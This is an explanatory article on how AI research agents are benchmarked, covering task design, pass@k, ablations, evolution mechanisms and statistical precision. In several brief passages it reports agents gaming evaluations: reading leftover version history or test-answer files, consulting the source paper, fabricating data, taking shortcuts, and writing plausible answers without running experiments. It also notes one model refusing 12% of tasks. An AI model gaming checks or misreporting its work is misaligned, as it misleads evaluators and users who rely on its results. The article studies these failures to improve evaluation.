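# Evaluating AI agents on scientific research tasks: benchmark design, success rates and the effect of evolution mechanisms

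## Research tasks, success rates and evolution mechanisms

An AI research agent is a program that uses a language model to do scientific work. The model reads an assignment, writes and runs code, looks at the results and chooses the next step. Researchers measure how well these agents perform using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of judging the output. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) compares its benchmark with 14 others, including CORE-Bench, whose 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences, and MLE-Bench, which reuses 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle.

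Many recent agents also keep material from earlier attempts, such as notes, working code or revised instructions, and their developers credit this with higher scores. This claim is hard to check because an agent that does better after ten attempts than after one may have learned something, or may just have had more chances to succeed.

### The parts of a task and of an agent

A task consists of instructions, data, a computing environment, a time limit and a grader, which is the program, model or person that judges the result. In AIRS-Bench, the instructions state a problem, describe a dataset and name the metric. The agent gets training data with answers and a test set without them. It has 24 hours and one graphics processor to train a model and write its predictions to a file. An evaluation script then compares the predictions with the withheld answers.

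*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 16 tasks of the same form, built from published microscopy studies. The agent receives raw images and a request in a biologist's words, and has up to four hours to deliver specified files, such as a table of cell positions. The published result serves as the hidden answer, so the instructions forbid the agent from looking up the source paper, which would make the task much easier.

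The agent consists of a backbone model, which is the language model that produces the text and code, and a harness, which is everything around it: prompts, tools, memory and the control code that decides when to call the model again. Some authors call all or part of the harness a "scaffold". A score measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

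Each type of grader has drawbacks. A program is cheap and consistent, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. A language model can grade free-form reports, but its verdicts vary and need checking against human experts, who are slow and expensive. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that penalised 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After repairs and a move to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Because the harness also changed, the 53-point gain can't be attributed to the grader's faults alone.

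### One task from instruction to verdict

Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, divided the analysis of a fruit-fly experiment into seven stages and set each as a task. The last stage is simple data analysis. Scientists had used light to alter the activity of particular nerve cells in ten genetic lines of fly, and wanted to know in which lines this changed how the flies walked.

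The instructions give the aim, the domain terms, the data formats and the criteria for success. The agent must write a script that compares each line with a control group using a Mann-Whitney U-test, which checks whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. The script outputs p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the light had no effect. While writing the script, the agent has only three of 44 videos or three of 11 experimental conditions, depending on the stage. The grader runs the finished script on the full dataset.

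The grader then compares the agent's conclusions with those of a scientist. For each line, it checks whether the two agree on the effect's significance in a slow and a fast phase at thresholds of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, which makes six comparisons per line. A disagreement still counts as correct if the two p-values are within 10% of each other. For example, if the scientist's p-value is 0.049, an agent's value of 0.051 is accepted at the 0.05 threshold, but 0.060 is not. One failed comparison fails the line, and a full pass requires all ten lines.

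Claude Opus 4.6, in the Claude Code harness, passed all three runs. GPT-5.4, in the Terminus-2 harness, got 93% of the lines right on average and passed one run in three.

The verdicts also depended on repairs to the task. An early version of the instructions did not define what counted as one sample, so agents pooled the data in different ways, some of them valid. The scientist's solution also contained a filtering step that was missing from the instructions. Horstmann and colleagues corrected both problems. They also found that the harness can make a large difference. In another stage, which involved locating 21 body points on each fly, GPT-5.4 passed all three runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and none of three in Terminus-2.

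### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

An agent's success rate on a task is the fraction of its runs that pass. Its success rate on a benchmark is usually the average over all tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* do. Pass@k was already in use for code generation when *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for customer service, where an agent has to work every time.

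If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then for a single task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, it fails three times in a row with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so its pass@3 is 66%. It succeeds three times in a row with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so its pass^3 is 3%. Over ten runs, the same agent has a pass@10 of 97% and a pass^10 of practically zero.

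In practice nobody knows *p*, and putting the observed fraction *c*/*n* into these formulas gives a biased result. Yao and colleagues instead count groups of runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right],$$

where the symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over tasks. With three successes in ten runs there are 120 ways to choose three runs. Thirty-five of those groups contain no success and one contains only successes, so the estimates are 71% for pass@3 and 0.8% for pass^3.

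Pass@3 and pass^3 have to be computed for each task before averaging over tasks, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and an agent always solves one and never solves the other. Its success rate, pass@3 and pass^3 are all 50%. An agent that solves each task half the time has the same success rate, but a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%.

Real agents solve some tasks every time and others only sometimes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks (refunds, bookings, insurance claims). Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 66.5% and solved 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them every time. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

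The appropriate measure of success in research depends on whether users can recognise a good run. If the task is to write a fast program, users can time each attempt and keep the fastest, so pass@k fairly describes what they will get if they are willing to run the agent repeatedly. On the microscopy tasks, Pan and colleagues found that, without the hidden answer, neither the time spent nor a score for the quality of the procedure separated correct runs from wrong ones. A biologist with ten conflicting cell counts gains little from one being correct if they can't tell which one it is.

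### Pass/fail scores, graded scores, floors and ceilings

A pass/fail score does not show how far a run was from the threshold. In one stage of the fly analysis, agents had to mark when each leg was on the ground. Horstmann and colleagues also gave each run a graded score on which 1.0 meant a pass. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code averaged 0.451 and GPT-5.4 in Codex averaged 0.929, but both failed all three runs. When the researchers doubled the tolerance, GPT-5.4 passed all three. That stage was unusually sensitive to the tolerance. Across all 96 runs in the study, 92% kept the same verdict under the looser standard.

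Graded scores preserve such differences, but they depend on how the scale is defined. Lupidi and colleagues rescale every AIRS-Bench result so that the worst run observed on a task scores 0 and the best published human result scores 1. Before rescaling, they take the negative logarithm of the distance to a perfect score, so that going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy counts as much as going from 90% to 99%. If the worst run had 90% accuracy and the best published result had 99%, an agent with 95% would score 0.30 on this scale, compared with 0.56 on a linear one.

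A floor effect occurs when tasks are so hard that nearly every agent scores close to zero, and a ceiling effect when they are so easy that nearly every agent scores close to the maximum. Both effects hide real differences between agents. No agent passed a single run of the fly-tracking stage, so a change that made an agent somewhat better at tracking could not have shown up in its success rate there. A graded score helps only if agents' scores are not also bunched at the bottom or top of its scale. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many runs, the usual cause is a broken task.

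Designers therefore aim for the range in between, but scores do not stay there. In its call for science tasks, Terminal-Bench aimed for the leading models to solve 10–20% of tasks at release, and GPT-6 Astra already scores 68.1% on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard.

### Kinds of evolution mechanism

An evolution mechanism is any procedure by which an agent uses earlier attempts to change what it carries forward. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) classifies such agents by what evolves (model, context, tools or architecture) and by when, how and where it evolves. *RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides what evolves into solutions, memory, harness, improvement strategy and model weights, a division that suits research agents better.

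The most direct evolution mechanism is storing solutions. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two program-search systems from Google DeepMind, keep a database of programs. A language model writes variations on good earlier programs, and the system adds those that score well to the database. Memory stores lessons about the work rather than solutions. The agent in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has a "skill writer" that can record short lessons after each attempt and a "skill picker" that chooses which of them to show the model next time.

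Other mechanisms change more of the agent. SIA can revise its own harness (the prompts, tools and workflow through which it calls the model). HyperAgents can also change its improvement strategy, the procedure that decides what to revise. SIA can also update the backbone model's weights, but Xu and colleagues turned this option off so that all four systems in their comparison ran on fixed weights. HyperAgents could still change four of the five components at once, so an overall gain does not show which change produced it.

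Mechanisms also differ in which tasks they aim to improve. Within-task evolution aims to improve the result on the same problem. The agent of Tam and colleagues attempts one machine-learning competition 100 times, receives a score after each attempt, and starts the next competition with an empty library of lessons. A lesson can therefore be useful even if it applies only to the current competition, such as a note that a certain setting crashes on its dataset.

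Cross-task evolution aims to improve an agent's results on problems it has not seen, which requires more general lessons. To measure it, Xu and colleagues let an agent evolve on one set of tasks, freeze its state, and give copies of the original and evolved agents the same new tasks. Without the freeze, the agent would keep learning during the test, and its score on the last task would depend on the tasks before it.

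### What an ablation measures

An ablation is a comparison in which the experimenter removes or replaces one component and holds everything else fixed. It shows what the same agent would have scored without that component, given the same resources and information.

A before-and-after comparison does not isolate a component's effect if the number of attempts also changes. If the developer of an agent with a 30% success rate per attempt adds a memory and reports that the agent now solves 66% of tasks within three attempts, the memory has contributed nothing, because three independent attempts without it also reach 66%. An ablation would show this by giving the version without memory three attempts too. A comparison with a rival system would not, because Tam and colleagues note that whole systems also differ in their search policy, prompts and tools. In their study, they change one component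 inside an otherwise identical agent, with the same starting solution and the same limit on the text that the model receives.

The experimenter still has to decide what replaces the removed component, because deleting an agent's notes, for example, also shortens its prompt. If the control version receives the raw record of earlier attempts, cut to the same length as the notes, the experiment tests whether writing notes is better than keeping logs. If it receives nothing, the experiment tests whether any record of the past helps, which may well be true even if notes are no better than logs. Components can also overlap, so an agent that stores both lessons and old programs may perform only slightly worse when one is removed but much worse when both are.

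The two sides of the comparison can differ in more than the component. They may have different computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the tightest and loosest resource limits, with the same model, harness and tasks. One side may also get more or longer attempts, or more feedback, such as the grader's score after each try. Feedback can also leak in by accident. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. Task order matters for an agent that learns as it goes, because a sequence that ends with easy tasks looks like progress. Chance alone can also produce a gain when there are few runs. On the microscopy tasks of Pan and colleagues, scores varied more between repeated runs of one agent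 than between different agents.

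## EXP-Bench: tasks taken from published papers

A published paper is a convenient source of benchmark tasks because it comes with a research question, a method and an answer to grade against. If the paper's code is also public, a benchmark designer can check that it produces that answer. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned 51 machine-learning papers into 461 tasks this way. The tested agents scored 20–35% on single aspects of an experiment, such as its design or its code, but the best agent completed only 0.5% of experiments correctly from start to finish.

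Those agents are long out of date, but the gap between partial and complete success still appears in benchmarks from autumn 2026. Much of the gap comes from how researchers combine the scores.

### From a paper to a task

Kon and colleagues started with papers from NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2024, two leading machine-learning conferences. They favoured papers with many citations and popular public code, assuming these were more likely to be reproducible. A language model then went through each paper twice, first to find the main findings and then to extract a research question, an outline of the method and the expected result from the evaluation sections, which it read one at a time. A final search of the whole paper, including the appendices, found set-up details that appeared far from the results they affected.

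Next, an AI agent received all of this and the complete code, and looked for the scripts that produced the result. This was much easier than the tested agents' job, because the agent already knew the answer and only had to find the code behind it. The researchers' pipeline ran the scripts in a clean environment and compared the output with the paper. If the run failed, the agent tried again. Once the scripts worked, the agent turned them into a plain-language list of required steps, which became the grading standard. When a task had no matching scripts, the researchers checked by hand that it agreed with the paper. A person also briefly reviewed every task at the end.

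The tested agent gets the question, an outline of the method and the code, with the relevant scripts and documentation removed. It does not get the paper, the expected result or the reference solution. It has to plan the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion within 40 minutes on four graphics processors.

### Four grades for one experiment

Grading starts with a language model checking the agent's logs for cheating, meaning runs in which the agent opened the paper, switched to another version of the code (where the deleted scripts might survive) or made up data. OpenAI's o3-mini then compares the agent's work with the reference solution. The design score is the share of required variables, constants and procedures that the agent's plan gets right, and the implementation score is the share of required steps present in its code. The conclusion score measures whether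 its answer agrees with the paper's. For execution, the researchers run the agent's code in a fresh environment to see whether it works and produces the expected outputs. The benchmark has 12,737 separately graded items, or about 28 per task.

The two best agents both used OpenHands, a general-purpose coding harness. Their scores, in per cent, were:

| Backbone model | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | All four correct |
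|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18.4 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 13.4 | 0.4 |

Running the code took so long that the researchers did it for only some of the tasks, 420 for o3-mini and 235 for Claude. The figures in the last column therefore correspond to two tasks for o3-mini and one for Claude. Because of this floor effect, the ranking of the two agents on complete experiments means very little.

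The separate grades show where the agents went wrong. Missing components accounted for 39.7% of failures in the implementation phase. In the execution phase, 29.4% of failures came from errors in configuring the software environment, such as a missing library.

### Why a joint pass condition gives such low scores

Suppose that an experiment has to meet four requirements and that an agent meets each of them 30% of the time. If the requirements are independent, the agent meets all four with probability

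$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.0081,$$

or 0.8%. To pass half of all tasks under the same rule, it would need 84% on each requirement.

Real requirements are not independent, mainly because some tasks are easier than others in every respect. Suppose an agent meets each requirement 50% of the time on the easy half of a benchmark and 10% of the time on the hard half. Its average on each requirement is still 30%, but it now passes 3.1% of tasks, nearly four times as many as before. In the extreme case, where the same 30% of runs meet every requirement, it passes 30%.

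Dependence can also lower the joint rate, for instance because code that does very little is more likely to run. Amazon's Nova Pro, in OpenHands, produced working code in 26.8% of the 56 runs that the researchers executed, and its implementations contained 19.5% of the required steps on average. None of its runs was both correct and executable. Kon and colleagues point out that even a mock implementation may execute successfully. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the other hand, 14.9% of runs met both conditions, compared with the 11.6% that multiplying its two scores would give. (The multiplication is only a rough guide, since the implementation score is an average share of steps and not a pass rate.)

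Kon and colleagues also added the conditions one at a time. With only the check for cheating, the average score across all the agents was 20.6%. It fell to 3.7% when they also required a correct design and conclusion, then to 0.4% when they added a correct implementation, and to 0.2% when they added working code.

Grader errors compound in the same way. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct items, an agent that gets all 28 items right on every task will still fail about a quarter of the tasks. A strict pass rate needs a much more accurate grader than an average score, which a few wrong verdicts hardly change.

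Someone who plans to hand over an experiment and rely on the result needs the joint rate. A developer deciding what to fix needs the separate scores, especially when the joint rate is close to zero. The separate scores are also a better guide for a scientist who is willing to finish the job, but only if they can tell which parts of the agent's work are sound. That may be hard, because agents in OpenHands often wrote plausible answers without running the experiment and still received points for design and implementation.

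### Best of three attempts, and valid submissions

Headline figures can also be based on different numbers of attempts. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes 102 tasks from 44 papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geography and psychology. For each task, the agent writes a Python program, which passes if its output meets that task's criterion. A program that predicts drug toxicity, for example, has to reach the accuracy that the reference program reliably achieves.

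The best agent in the main comparison was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple loop that let it run its program and fix the errors. Without hints from experts, it solved 32.4% of the tasks in at least one of three runs (pass@3) and an average of 22.9% in a single run. If the tasks had been equally hard, the pass@3 would have been 54%, so this agent too was solving many of the same tasks each time.

About 84% of its programs ran without errors in a single attempt, so running without errors is a poor proxy for correctness. *SciNav* (2026) found the same problem in a sample of a newer agent's failures on ScienceAgentBench. In 68.4% of them, the agent's programs ran but did not meet the requirements. In another 15.8%, the agent found a correct solution but did not choose it. A best-of-three score hides failures of this last kind because the benchmark's grader picks the best attempt.

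Lupidi and colleagues measure separately whether an AIRS-Bench agent delivers anything usable and how good it is. They tested 14 combinations of model and harness on 20 tasks from 17 papers. The paper gives both 55% and 59% as the share of runs that ended in a valid submission. The average normalised score was 24.1%, where 100% matches the best published result. Invalid runs count as zero in that average, so the valid ones must have averaged roughly 40%. Agents that always deliver mediocre work could have produced the same overall average, but their developers would have a different problem to solve.

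### Weaknesses of tasks based on papers

Papers and their code are public, so a model may have been trained on the solution. Deleting scripts from the repository does not prevent a model from reproducing them, and an agent's logs do not reliably show when it has used a memorized solution. Chen and colleagues therefore removed five random data points from each test set where possible, so that a memorized program that loads the original data gives results that no longer match. In tasks that involve training a model, they also replaced the test answers with dummy values, after noticing that some agents read the answers from the file. These changes do not prevent a model from recalling which method worked best.

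Lupidi and colleagues withhold the best published method and its score, but the datasets are public. *NatureBench* (2026), which takes its tasks from papers in Nature-family journals, reports scores only after a judge has removed submissions that took shortcuts. The judge removed 13 submissions from GPT-5.5, more than from any other agent.

In *PaperBenchX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) instead give the agent the paper. Because the agent can read the published numbers, they award no credit for reporting them. They delete the agent's output files, rerun its whole workflow in a clean environment without internet access, and grade only what the rerun produces. They also keep 81 of their 93 tasks private, to keep them out of future training data. Other designers avoid published solutions by generating tasks automatically from raw data, as Xu and colleagues do in RecurSciBench, or by choosing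 questions that have no published answer.

A paper also shows only one way of reaching its result, and a grader that works from the paper may reject others. In EXP-Bench, adding a model that the reference solution did not include could count as a design error. Chen and colleagues saw the same risk when people graded programs against a step-by-step rubric. A grader could overlook that an agent's random forest worked as well as the neural network (a different type of model) in the reference program. Their main success rate avoids this problem because it depends only on the program's output.

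AIRS-Bench also grades only the result, so agents are free to find better methods. In one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the best published result was 90.5%, from a single language model trained on the dataset. An agent combined two such models and reached 93.1%. Grading by result works less well when an answer's validity depends partly on the method, as in a physical simulation. For such tasks, Wu and colleagues had experts write down acceptable alternatives in advance, then tested the grader on correct, partly correct and invalid solutions.

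Finally, the paper or the task may contain mistakes. Kon and colleagues' test runs catch results that the code can't reproduce, but not a flawed analysis that it can. Lupidi and colleagues traced each published score to its source, checked that the metric and data split were the same, and replaced the score if they found a better one. Chen and colleagues had nine experts review their tasks, and revised 41 sets of instructions as a result. *ScienceCUA* (2026) describes an audit of all 169 tasks in ScienceBoard, an established benchmark for agents that operate scientific software. The audit found faults in the instructions, reference answers and graders.

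Careful checking took more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work for PaperBenchX, or about ten hours per task. Checking also excludes papers that nobody can reproduce with reasonable effort. Chen and colleagues kept only Python programs that finish within ten minutes. Scores on such benchmarks probably overstate how well an agent would do on a paper picked at random.

### Scores since 2025

The newest comparable scores come from other benchmarks, so they can't show how a current agent would score on EXP-Bench. PaperBenchX is the closest, because its agents also have to reproduce an experiment and support the paper's claim. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tests agents on repairing and extending large scientific programs. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduced AARRI-Bench, a set of everyday research-intern tasks that researchers wrote by hand from their own experience.

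| Benchmark | Tasks | Pass condition | Best agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBenchX, Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | 93 experiments in specialised scientific software | weighted score above 90% | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 14.0% |
| ScienceIDE-Hard, *ScienceIDE*, September 2026 | 85 repairs and additions to scientific code | strict success within one hour | Fable 5.1 | 67.1% |
| *NatureBench*, June 2026 | tasks from Nature-family papers | result at least equals the best published one | Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.8% |
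| AARRI-Bench, Wang and colleagues, June 2026 | 82 short research tasks | all required conditions met | Claude Opus 4.7 in Mini-SWE-Agent | 68.3% |

These figures do not form a timeline. Fable 5.1 passed 67.1% of the tasks in ScienceIDE-Hard but only 12.9% of those in PaperBenchX, although the two benchmarks appeared about a month apart. (In PaperBenchX it also refused 12% of the tasks, which Opus 5 then attempted in its place.)

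On PaperBenchX, GPT-6 Astra scored 73% for modelling, 69% for execution and 53% for validation (showing that the results support the paper's claim). It fully reproduced 13 of 93 experiments, whereas the best agent on EXP-Bench completed two of 420. Part of the difference comes from the rules. On PaperBenchX, an agent can lose almost 10% of the points and still pass, and it gets the paper and typically seven hours. But the simulation software is more specialised than anything in EXP-Bench. Even allowing for these differences, the 0.5% success rate from EXP-Bench is no longer a reasonable estimate of how often a leading agent can complete an experiment.

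Runs that did well on modelling and execution usually failed overall. Across all ten agents, 304 runs scored at least 80% on both, and only 53 of them passed. In a task involving an optical coupler, GPT-6 Astra's simulation ran but did not establish what the paper had claimed, so the agent got full marks for execution and 41.9% for validation.

Progress on AIRS-Bench has been more modest. Lupidi and colleagues' agents beat the best published result on four of the 20 tasks in at least one run. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, report six for a newer agent, which used stronger models and, in its main experiments, eight graphics processors instead of one.

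The 68.3% on AARRI-Bench is the highest figure in the table, but nearly all of the benchmark's tasks take less than ten minutes. Wang and colleagues chose tasks that people find easy and agents tend to get wrong. They conclude that a simple harness can beat a complex one, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.3% in the minimal Mini-SWE-Agent and 62.2% in Claude Code. The difference is five tasks, which is weak evidence for a general rule. In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript with fabricated data, in which all the results end in the same decimal digits. Of the 16 combinations of model and harness, only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code noticed.

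## Terminal-Bench-Science: how precise a success rate is

A gap of five tasks out of 82 is weak evidence because chance affects every score. An agent would pass a slightly different set of tasks if it ran again, and its total would change if the designers had picked other tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science is a good case for estimating both effects. It contains 70 tasks that scientists contributed from their own research, and each agent attempts every task three times.

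### From 920 proposals to 70 tasks

A group led by researchers at Stanford University built the benchmark with the team behind Terminal-Bench. They invited scientists to propose computational work that leading agents should be able to do but can't yet. According to the announcement, reviewers approved 464 of 920 proposals. Contributors then submitted 386 tasks as code, and version 0.1, released in August 2026, includes 70 of them.

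Nineteen tasks come from the life sciences, 17 each from the physical sciences and mathematics, nine from engineering and eight from the Earth sciences. In one task, the agent uses satellite images and an expert's written rules to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained. Another requires a proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A scientist from the field judged whether each task was realistic and valid, a technical reviewer inspected its construction and its grader, and a "bar raiser" made a final quality check. According to Snorkel AI, a company that supports the benchmark, tasks also go through trial runs before acceptance, to confirm that they are solvable and have no easy shortcuts. These runs use a leading agent, a known solution, or an agent that tries to cheat.

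The agent has to produce a concrete output, such as a dataset, a simulation or a proof. A program checks this output against tests that the agent can't see (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1*). Grading takes place in a separate environment from the agent's. In its call for tasks, Snorkel AI required the tests to be deterministic, so that the same output always gets the same verdict. If an agent passes a task on one run and fails it on another, the grader is therefore probably not the cause. This rule also excludes open-ended tasks, such as choosing a question worth studying.

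Reviewers also rejected tasks that leading agents already solved easily, using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to set the difficulty. This may have put those two models at a disadvantage, because a task that Opus 5 failed through bad luck or a peculiar weakness was more likely to be kept. Later models were not used to select tasks, so comparing them with these two may somewhat exaggerate progress.

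### The scores at launch and since

Terminal-Bench published results for nine agents at launch, ranging from 30.0% for Opus 5 to 3.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has since added newer models, the latest released on 22 September 2026. These are the top six, of which the lower three were the top three at launch.

| Model | Harness | Passes in 210 runs | Success rate | Listed margin | Total cost |
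|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 143 | 68.1% | ±3.2 | $4,997 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 133 | 63.3% | ±3.3 | $4,874 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 84 | 40.0% | ±3.4 | $6,250 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 63 | 30.0% | ±3.2 | $6,990 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 47 | 22.4% | ±2.9 | $4,220 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 45 | 21.4% | ±2.8 | $14,180 |

(The pass counts follow from the published percentages.)

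Chance can't plausibly explain the 38-point gap between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. But only two runs separate GPT-5.6 Sol from Fable 5, and ten separate the two leaders.

Rankings within a single field rest on even fewer runs. Terminal-Bench reported at launch that Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for second place in engineering, each passing 4 of 27 runs. Opus 5 led Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every field except mathematics, where it passed 13 of 51 runs, compared with 17 for Fable 5 and 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

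### The standard error, and what more runs do to it

Suppose first that an agent attempts each of the 70 tasks once and passes 30% of them. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar scientific work, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{70}} = 0.055,$$

or 5.5 percentage points. Another 70 tasks from the same pool would typically give a score that differs from the agent's true average by about this much. A 95% confidence interval is roughly two standard errors either way, so it runs from 19% to 41%.

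The 70 tasks are not a random sample of science, because volunteers proposed them and reviewers picked hard ones that a program could grade. The standard error estimates only how much the score would vary if the same process produced a new set of tasks. It doesn't account for the way the tasks were selected.

Running each task three times produces 210 results, but these contain less information than 210 separate tasks would. If a task is too hard for the agent, it will probably fail all three times, and the second and third failures tell us little. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split the variance of an average score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

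$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}.$$

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *T* is the number of runs per task. The between-task variance σ_b² measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from one task to another. The within-task variance σ_w² measures how much its results vary when it repeats the same task. Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty in the success rate from both sources, while adding runs per task reduces only the within-task part.

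The balance between the two parts is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which Mustahsan and colleagues borrow from psychology and medicine:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

An ICC of 1 means that the agent always passes or always fails any given task. An ICC of 0 means that every task is equally hard for it, so all the variation comes from inconsistency. On GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, the measured values ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty level.

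The published averages for Terminal-Bench-Science don't reveal its ICC. If it were 0.6, a score of 30% on 70 tasks would have these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Runs per task | For similar tasks in general | For these 70 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 4.2 | 0 |

The middle column applies to estimating how well the agent handles this kind of work. Even with unlimited runs, that estimate would have a standard error of 4.2 points, because the benchmark has only 70 tasks. The right-hand column applies only to whether the agent would get the same score if it were run on the same benchmark again.

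The leaderboard's margins are poorly suited to both questions. The ±3.2 for Opus 5 is what the simple formula gives if the 210 trials are treated as independent. With an ICC of 0.6, that margin is too small for a claim about scientific work in general and too large for a claim about these 70 tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues give both this formula and the one that splits the variance, but the two agree only if the ICC is zero.

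For a fixed number of runs, many tasks with few runs each give a more precise success rate than few tasks with many runs each. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues with 400 runs and tasks that differ a lot in difficulty, spreading the runs over 100 tasks instead of ten lowers the standard error by 68%. A benchmark like Terminal-Bench-Science can add runs by paying for them, but each new task needs a scientist with a suitable problem and several reviewers.

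### What a change in ICC means

Mustahsan and colleagues want developers to publish the ICC alongside accuracy to show how consistent an agent is. They ran models with web search 64 times on each GAIA question. On the hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.629. The higher ICC means that GPT-5's results depended more on the question and less on chance.

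They also suggest that developers replacing one component agent with another should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. This rule is too strict, because a better agent can have a lower ICC. An agent that always solves one of two tasks and never the other has a success rate of 50% and an ICC of 1. If a new version solves each task 90% of the time, its success rate rises to 90%, but its ICC falls to 0 because the tasks no longer differ in difficulty. Most users would prefer the new version. The within-task variance, which the researchers also recommend reporting, measures inconsistency more directly. The ICC is more useful for planning how many tasks and runs an experiment needs. Estimating the ICC requires between eight and 16 runs per task for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning.

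### How much one agent's score varies between runs

Many papers report a single run per task, which doesn't show how much results vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems with automatic tests. It combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random the model's choice of each word is). Each of the 12 combinations was run ten times on all 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 runs.

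The gap between the best and worst of ten identical evaluations ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, the model Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. A developer who got the low score before a change and the high score after it could report a five-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

The same model and harness still scored between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature 0, a setting that should in theory make a model choose the same words every time. Small rounding differences, which depend for instance on how the server groups requests, can change a word, and everything the agent does afterwards may then differ. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text. Temperature 0 can also make an agent worse. In the simpler of the two harnesses, DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained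 for coding, solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

These models are weak by current standards, and stronger ones may be more consistent. But most research benchmarks have far fewer than 500 problems. The ten scores of Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at its normal temperature had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. On 70 tasks with a similar mix of difficulty, the standard deviation would be √(500/70) times as large, or 3.7 points. That is close to the 3.5 points in the table above for a single run on a fixed set of 70 tasks.

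### Comparing two agents task by task

Much of the uncertainty in a score comes from the choice of tasks. If the designers happened to choose unusually hard ones, two agents tested on the same benchmark would probably both score lower. Comparing the agents task by task removes much of this shared effect, but comparing their averages as if they came from separate experiments leaves it in.

Suppose agent A solves 21 of the 70 tasks and agent B solves 15, with one run each. The difference is 8.6 percentage points. If the two scores came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 7.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

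If the 15 tasks B solves are all among the 21 A solves, the agents disagree on six tasks, and A solves all six. If the agents were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the same agent would win all six only 3% of the time. If A instead solves 14 tasks that B fails, and B solves eight that A fails, their average success rates are still the same. But a split at least that uneven would occur 29% of the time by chance, so this result is no reason to prefer A.

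McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, uses this idea. It ignores the tasks on which both agents pass or both fail, and computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_{01}-n_{10}|-1)^2}{n_{01}+n_{10}},$$

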